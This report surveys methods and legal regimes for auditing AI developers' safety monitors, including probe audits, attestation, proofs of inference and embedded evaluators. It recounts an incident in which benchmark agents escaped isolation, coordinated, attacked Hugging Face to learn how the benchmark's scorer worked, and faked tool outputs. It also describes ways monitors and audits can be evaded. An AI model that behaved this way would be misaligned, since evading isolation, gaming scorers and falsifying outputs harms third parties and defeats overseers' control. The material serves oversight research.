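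*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an audit run inside protected hardware. The developer loads its model, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The hardware runs the test and signs the results, which go into a public registry. Users can later verify that they are talking to the model that passed. The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama-3.1, but the auditor's code could also include a probe that reads the model's activations.

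In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether trusted execution environments could handle models with billions of parameters. Speed no longer seems to be an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that these environments lowered the throughput of language models on NVIDIA's B200 by only 1% to 3%, though the loss was 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in the result.

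According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the direct links used to run large models on several processors. The newer B100 generation encrypts both. Encryption matters for an audit because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, usually has physical control of the machine.

### A worked example with the auditor's own probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model's activations show when it deliberately gives a false answer. The auditor has collected 1,000 of the model's replies through the API and labelled each one honest or deceptive. The developer won't release the weights but is willing to run a probe.

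1. Both sides agree on terms before anyone sees a score. They specify the checkpoint, the layer (number 40 of 80), and the rule of averaging activations over each reply. They also agree on one probe, with one score per test conversation.
2. The auditor sends 400 conversations without their labels. The developer returns one averaged list of 8,192 activations for each, and the auditor uses these to fit a linear probe and set a threshold.
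3. The auditor sends the other 600 conversations in random order, 300 of them deceptive. The developer computes the averaged activations, stores them, and sends the auditor a hash of each list.
4. Only then does the auditor send the probe, which is 8,193 numbers. The developer returns 600 scores.
5. The auditor compares the scores with the secret labels.

If 270 of 300 deceptive replies and six of 300 honest ones score above the threshold, the detection rate is 90% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 93%) and the false positive rate is 2% (about 1% to 4%).

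The terms specify the checkpoint because fine-tuning can ruin a probe. They specify the layer because, if either side could try every layer and report the best, chance alone would raise the result. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that selection raises the floor for its probes' scores from the usual 0.5 to between 0.71 and 0.77. The output limit stops the auditor from copying the activations with a long series of probes. In this example, the developer releases about 3.3 million numbers, while the layer's full activations would contain 8.2 billion if the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens.

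If the auditor keeps the labels secret, the developer can't simply return high scores for the deceptive replies and low ones for the rest, but it can read the conversations and guess many of the labels. The hashes fix the activations before the developer sees the probe. The auditor can then ask for 20 of the stored lists, check them against the hashes, and recompute the scores. The developer could still guess the labels, fit a similar probe of its own, and store altered activations. To rule that out, the auditor would have to watch a replay in a secure room or require one of the proofs described below.

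The auditor may need far fewer examples. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a probe trained on 20 labelled pairs came within 1% of the AUROC reached with all the data. If the developer runs the auditor's probe on live traffic, the auditor also benefits from the low running cost, which otherwise helps only the developer.

After the test, the developer has the probe and all 1,000 conversations, so the auditor needs new conversations for the next audit, and probably a new probe.

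### When only the developer can run the monitor

Some developers won't run outside probes, and some monitors, such as OpenAI's chain of classifiers and investigators, are too complicated to hand over. An auditor can still test these monitors by sending conversations with known problems through ordinary customer accounts and asking the developer which ones the monitor flagged.

Suppose the auditor plants 300 cases and the monitor flags all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is

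(1 − p)^300

Suppose an auditor tests a monitor on 300 cases it should flag, and it misses none. A monitor with a 1% miss rate would have a 4.9% chance of this result, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. A single miss raises this bound to 1.6%, and ten misses raise it to 5.6%. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases without a miss.

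The bound applies only to cases like the ones the auditor planted. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed attacks spread over several turns about three times as often as short requests, so an auditor who planted only short requests would have badly underestimated its miss rate.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that detects hidden training from a graphics processor's electrical current rather than a model's activations. When the data used to set its alarm threshold included some training, the monitor stopped detecting a hidden run. It raised no more alarms on declared work than a working monitor, so nothing looked wrong. When contamination fully disabled the monitor, it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so one planted training run would expose the failure. A less contaminated monitor could pass that test because it could still flag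 ordinary training while missing the hidden run.

The developer must not be able to recognise the planted cases, so the auditor can spread them over several accounts and mix them with harmless conversations. Before starting, the auditor can also give the developer a hash of the full list of cases. When the auditor later reveals the list, the developer can use the hash to confirm that nobody changed the list after seeing the alerts.

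Misconduct by the model itself is harder to plant, because the auditor can't make the model misbehave on demand. If 300 tempting tasks produce only 20 bad replies and the monitor catches all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate is 14%.

The developer can do much of the work if the auditor checks a random sample of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops protocols in which the model's owner performs many resource-intensive evaluations and the auditor checks far fewer. In the simplest version, the developer commits to 10,000 graded results before the auditor picks 59 at random to regrade. If the developer falsified 5% of the results, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified result.

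### Why a detection rate alone misleads

When half of the replies were bad, as in its test, about 95% of the best split-personality reviewer's alarms were correct. Real misconduct is much rarer. With 100 bad replies in a million, its detection rate of 96.6% and false positive rate of 4.7% give

correct alarms = 0.966 × 100 ≈ 97

false alarms = 0.047 × 999,900 ≈ 47,000

Only about one alarm in 490 is correct. If each takes five minutes to read, reviewing them all takes about 3,900 hours. Keeping the detection rate at 96.6% and lowering the false positive rate makes a large difference:

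| False positive rate | False alarms per million replies | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 47,000 | 1 in 490 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 105 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 6 |

An auditor needs many harmless test cases as well as harmful ones. If a monitor raises no alarm on 300 harmless conversations, its false positive rate could still be 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless conversations without an alarm. The developer's count of alarms on real traffic gives a similar figure with less work, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

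### Log samples and dismissed alerts

Planted cases test only problems that the auditor has thought of, so the auditor should also read real conversations where the law and the users' agreements allow it. A random sample will rarely reveal the monitor's misses. In the example above, about three of the 953,000 replies that the reviewer doesn't flag are bad. An auditor who reads 3,000 of these unflagged replies at random has about a 1% chance of finding a bad one.

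Random samples are better for checking that the monitor ran on every conversation, and for finding common harms that nobody built a monitor for. The auditor should choose the sample, not the developer. The developer can first give the auditor a hash of the complete log, and the auditor then picks record numbers at random.

The developer could still leave conversations out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. The auditor would receive only the hashes. A secure cluster that the auditor trusts could later check the records without showing anyone the text. The device wouldn't cover traffic inside the data centre, where an agent could also do damage.

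Dismissed alerts are a better place to look for mistakes than unflagged replies. Suppose the developer's staff confirm 60 of the 97 correct alarms and dismiss the other 37 along with the false ones. About one dismissed alert in 1,270 is then a real problem, compared with one unflagged reply in 280,000. An auditor who reads 3,000 dismissed alerts should find two or three that were wrongly dismissed, and would probably find more by starting with the highest-scoring ones.

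The auditor should also find out what happened after the monitor flagged the planted cases. If the monitor flagged all 300 but staff dismissed 60, the whole system missed 20%.

### Proving which monitor ran

A developer could pass all these tests but still use a weaker model or monitor for everyone else. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a version of this called fairwashing, in which a provider gives users a biased model and switches to an unbiased one during an audit.

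Remote attestation can show that a particular monitor ran on a particular reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A public program contains the monitor and passes every message to and from the developer's private agent. Protected hardware measures the program when it loads. For each reply, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The measurement no longer matches if the developer changes the monitor, and the hash no longer matches if the developer changes the reply. The researchers tried both and also altered the signed document, and verification caught all 210 attempts.

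The system increased response times by 34% on average. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and checking took five. The computer cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

In this experiment, both the agent and the content-safety monitor called language models through outside APIs. The attestation showed that the program made those calls, but the user still had to trust the companies that answered them.

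Anyone who checks the proof needs the monitor's code, but that code also helps attackers look for weaknesses. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to keep the code private. The developer runs two public programs on protected hardware. One compiles the private code, and the other checks it for an agreed property. Each issues a signed certificate, and the running service then proves that it is the program named in the certificates. An outsider learns that the code has the property without reading it.

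A monitor also depends on its weights and settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public list, fixed in advance, of approved hashes for the model, prompt and software. For a monitored model, the list could also cover the probe and its threshold, so the developer couldn't quietly raise the threshold after the audit.

Proof that a monitor ran does not show that it works well. One monitor that Jin and colleagues tested, the open-weight safety classifier Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were wrong. Every unsafe reply it missed could still have come with valid proof.

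### Proofs that don't rely on trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a reply, without requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a server running a model multiplies x = (1, 2) by a table W with rows (2, 3) and (5, 1), which gives y = (8, 7). A checker who has chosen the random numbers r = (1, 3) can compute r·W = (17, 6) once and keep it secret. For any later x, r·y should equal (17, 6)·x. Here both are 29. If the server had returned (8, 8), r·y would be 32 and the check would fail. For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 16,000 multiplications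 instead of 67 million. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the client stores products like r·W. For a 400-gigabyte version of Llama 4, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes, and the server does no extra work.

A full proof must cover every step of the computation and, if the weights are private, keep them hidden. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover must account for every intermediate value, including activations, using arithmetic that AI chips handle slowly. Proofs have nevertheless quickly become more efficient. The next table compares zkLLM, an earlier system, with two systems released in November 2026, Anthropic's research prototype FlashProve and the open-source Sable.

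| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in these tests | 13 billion weights | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token |
| Proving time | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |
| Proof size | Under 0.2 megabytes | 141 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

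FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and cover slightly different claims. Sable's proofs also reveal some information, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the current version for open-weight models.

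Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic takes far longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main multiplications in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model, for one token, would take 34 hours with floating-point numbers, compared with 95 seconds with whole numbers.

Solberg found that the integer version and the original model agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. A failed match therefore doesn't show that a provider cheated. A developer that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the integer version to its customers.

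Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, much shorter than many real conversations, and doesn't hide the model's architecture. By default, each proof covers only one generated token. An optional setting checks the whole reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short.

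Weaker checks need much less computation. In the method that Anchuri and colleagues propose, the developer commits to all the activations from a run. The auditor picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values in the previous layer, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Checking isolated values didn't work well, because differences between models mostly showed up in the later layers. The proposed method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, it caught every case where the model was swapped for one that behaved very differently, but it isn't designed to detect small changes. It also reveals some of the model's internal values.

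*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) offers a compromise by proving only a random selection of layers. The paper reports only one application of this method to a 70-billion-parameter model.

Fully proving all of a large service's traffic still takes too much computation. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second, proving a million 1,000-token conversations a day would take about 105 H100 processors running continuously. But an auditor could ask for proofs of 300 conversations, chosen at random after the developer has sent the replies. One H100 could produce those in about 45 minutes. If 1% of the replies came from a different model, the auditor would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that the developer couldn't prove.

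FlashProve and Sable produce proofs for a model's replies but not for probe scores. Adding a linear probe to the proof should require little extra computation, because the proof already covers the activations and the probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model. The auditor would then know that the agreed probe had run on the agreed model. But a useless probe would pass the same check, so the auditor would still need the planted cases to test whether the probe works.

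## What audit laws and evaluator programmes let outsiders inspect

An auditor who wants to run a probe on a developer's servers, or to plant test cases and see which ones raise an alert, needs the developer's cooperation. Sometimes a law can compel it. Otherwise the auditor gets only the access that the developer offers in a contract or a public promise. To compare these arrangements, it helps to ask who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can read activations or weights, whether the auditor may test the developer's own monitors, and who controls what the auditor publishes.

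### What the European Commission can demand

On paper, the European Union's AI Act gives its regulator very deep access to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 92 (European Commission official online text, with amendments up to 27 July 2026), the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

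According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the power to request information is the foundation of the EU AI Act's enforcement. Inspecting the model itself is therefore a fallback for questions of compliance.

Article 92 mentions neither weights nor activations. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July and now in force, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is in use. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The regulation's article on access doesn't mention activations either, but an evaluator with all of this access could read them, run probes or fine-tune the model.

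Each request has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. A suspicion that a model could help someone build a weapon might justify taking the weights and fine-tuning them, but a dispute over missing paperwork probably wouldn't.

Under the regulation, the Commission can also order the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to study the test questions and prepare for the next round. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the access has to be.

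It is less clear whether evaluators may test the developer's monitors. The AI Office can question the developer about its internal safeguards before requesting access. Access to the hosting infrastructure would probably include any monitors that run there. But the Act refers to evaluating the model, so a developer could argue that a separate monitor is outside the evaluation.

The Commission chooses any outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or from the Act's scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared owners, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The independence test may be awkward to apply, because many people with experience evaluating frontier models gained it under contracts with the companies that make them.

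The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the articles on their appointment give them no right to publish. They work on the Commission's behalf, so an evaluation could be thorough without the public learning much from it.

### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most capable models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the code's rules on outside evaluators. Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the model is comparably safe to an established one or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

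The evaluators must get "adequate access", and the examples include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. An evaluator negotiating with a signatory can therefore cite the explicit mention of activations. But the list only gives examples of what might be adequate, so the two sides could still agree on less.

The developer chooses the evaluator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It is unclear how this applies to a firm that earns much of its income from auditing one developer.

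The developer must also write and publish a summary of its model report, with high-level descriptions of its risk assessment and safeguards, if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office gets more information than the public does. On request, a signatory must give it a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures. After a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, the signatory normally has five days to send an initial report. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, must include a root-cause analysis that covers the model outputs behind the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

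### American disclosure rules and the White House accord

As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. It doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator, and it gives any evaluator they do hire no right to see activations, weights or monitors.

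The table below doesn't cover New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, or the FRONTIER Act bill in Congress (H.R. 9925). Readers who need the full US position will also need to check the current texts of these.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters reports that it does not specify how to conduct these reviews, so companies could keep their promise while giving evaluators very different amounts of access.

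| Regime | Who chooses the auditor | Activations or weights | The developer's monitors | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation (binding) | The Commission | Weights, if the request includes them; these would allow activations to be read | Not mentioned, but possible through access to the infrastructure | The Commission; the experts have a duty of confidentiality |
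| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer | Activations are an example of adequate access | The evaluators' stated task is to assess the model | The developer publishes a summary |
| White House accord (voluntary) | In practice, the developer | No terms | Safety practices are in scope, without a method | No terms |

### Four levels of assurance

When an accord promises an "independent" audit, the public learns little about how far to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to solve this problem. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI.

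AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors make even fewer assumptions. Because an AAL-4 audit has to rule out significant deception, it would presumably need something like hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs.

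The levels don't correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. Reading a model's activations wouldn't be enough for AAL-2 if the auditor still had to take the company's word for everything else.

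An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) fits the description of AAL-1, at the lower end of the scale. METR received API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and written answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went somewhat further by covering models that customers couldn't yet use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, again with raw chains of thought.

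### Six days inside OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI later in 2026 gave outsiders a much closer look at one company's records. In July, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through a specified vulnerability. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

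In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR, works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems.

They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

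- Which models took part, and were they for testing only?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could thus explain what the agents had done, but an auditor would have needed a different agreement to determine whether OpenAI had been careless.

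OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like this mostly finds agents that the company already knows were involved. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

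To check how complete the new set was, they then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can use the same check whenever the developer selects the records.

**The investigators couldn't query the main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. Nobody outside could rerun the model with different instructions to see whether it would attack again, or replay the transcripts to read its activations.

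The investigation relied mainly on text, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The text revealed a lot, including that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. But agents had faked the output of some of their own tool calls in at least 7% of the transcripts. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

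**An investigator from the same model family**

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so three people working 12-hour days for six days could have read about four million. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran the other 5% or so of the attacking agents.

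This made the analysis less independent than the investigators were. They report that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying to them, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

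The investigators were allowed to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

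They also say they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness. Still, an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Outsiders who tested the monitors

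In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

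The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had redacted something. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

Developers sometimes let outsiders test their monitors, and they can benefit from it. The public gained less, because readers of the summary couldn't tell how serious the omitted findings were.

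### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

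Depending on the assessment, OpenAI promises access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and researchers. A newsletter post by thezvi quotes the four sets of terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from the run, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
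| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
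| Goodfire | Model internals during training runs | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Some lessons and findings |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose task expressly involves reading model internals. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work and will use it to fix problems in training. This could improve OpenAI's models, but it is closer to outside help with self-monitoring than to an audit. thezvi makes a similar point and notes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

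The other three may be able to do more with their checkpoints than the published terms specify. METR's terms mention sampling from the checkpoints, which means generating text. The terms neither guarantee nor rule out access to activations for METR or Apollo.

Apollo's project comes closest to an audit of OpenAI's claims. Six people will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo could compare the chain of thought with activations in cases of known subversion, it could test whether the activations reveal anything the chain of thought leaves out.

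METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed with METR to a broader test of its monitors, but they haven't settled the test's scope. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a wider survey of misaligned behaviour.

Transluce initially has only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow this with about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how evaluation results affect release decisions.

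### Anthropic's evaluators

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. NPR describes the planned access as employee-like, but when Reuters reported on it in October, Anthropic had not yet decided what its evaluators could see or how they would report their findings. It is therefore too early to say that Faculty has access to Claude's activations or Anthropic's probes.

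### Who has the last word on a report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting evaluators publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

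Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators with which it has already worked control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty would have less freedom to publish than Anthropic's established partners.

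OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't ask to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The review of its monitors was an exception, because METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the redactions on their own.

To keep trade secrets from reaching competitors, developers and evaluators have discussed having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk. If a particular training method teaches a model to deceive its monitors, for example, the developer could withhold the description of the method as confidential, and the public would have to accept the conclusion without seeing that evidence.

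Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Readers would then know that information is missing, which they couldn't tell from the public summary of the monitor review.

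### Money and close ties

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits in six days. The credits paid for the agents that read the transcripts, and METR could not have completed the investigation in the time available without the credits. METR has disclosed that free access to models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees.

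Accenture's conflict is more directly commercial. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. A critical report from Faculty could harm that business. Neither company mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

Auditors with no ties to the companies they assess would be hard to recruit. The field has a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, and most people with the right expertise have probably worked with or for those companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review, and for a body to supervise them, modelled on the American one for accounting firms. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, which would themselves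 have to meet the proposed standards.

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Critics argue that OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the scopes are very narrow and only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

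That last rule matters most for information that OpenAI would rather not disclose. An auditor can only ask for a document they know exists, and they often learn about it from an employee. An employee worried about a monitor is unlikely to speak up if the auditor has to tell the company first.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It also cites METR's view, from October, that independent experiments would ideally include access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

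Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same criticism. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell the assessors.

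OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request an official statement about something they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

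OpenAI has a point about depth, since an assessor who can sample unreleased checkpoints and read training data can examine far more than an API customer can. But these assessors agreed in advance what to examine, whereas employees can usually pursue a problem into other areas. The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

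More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter listing minimum conditions for outside evaluation of AI models, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

A developer could instead spread its effort over more outsiders with ordinary access. One auditor who runs 3,000 tests has a 3% chance of seeing the travel assistant's one-in-100,000 invented refund policy, but if 50 groups each run 3,000 tests, the chance that at least one sees it is about 78%. The groups are also likely to try different tests, and they can repeat each other's experiments. Groups that haven't signed a confidentiality agreement can publish without anyone's approval.

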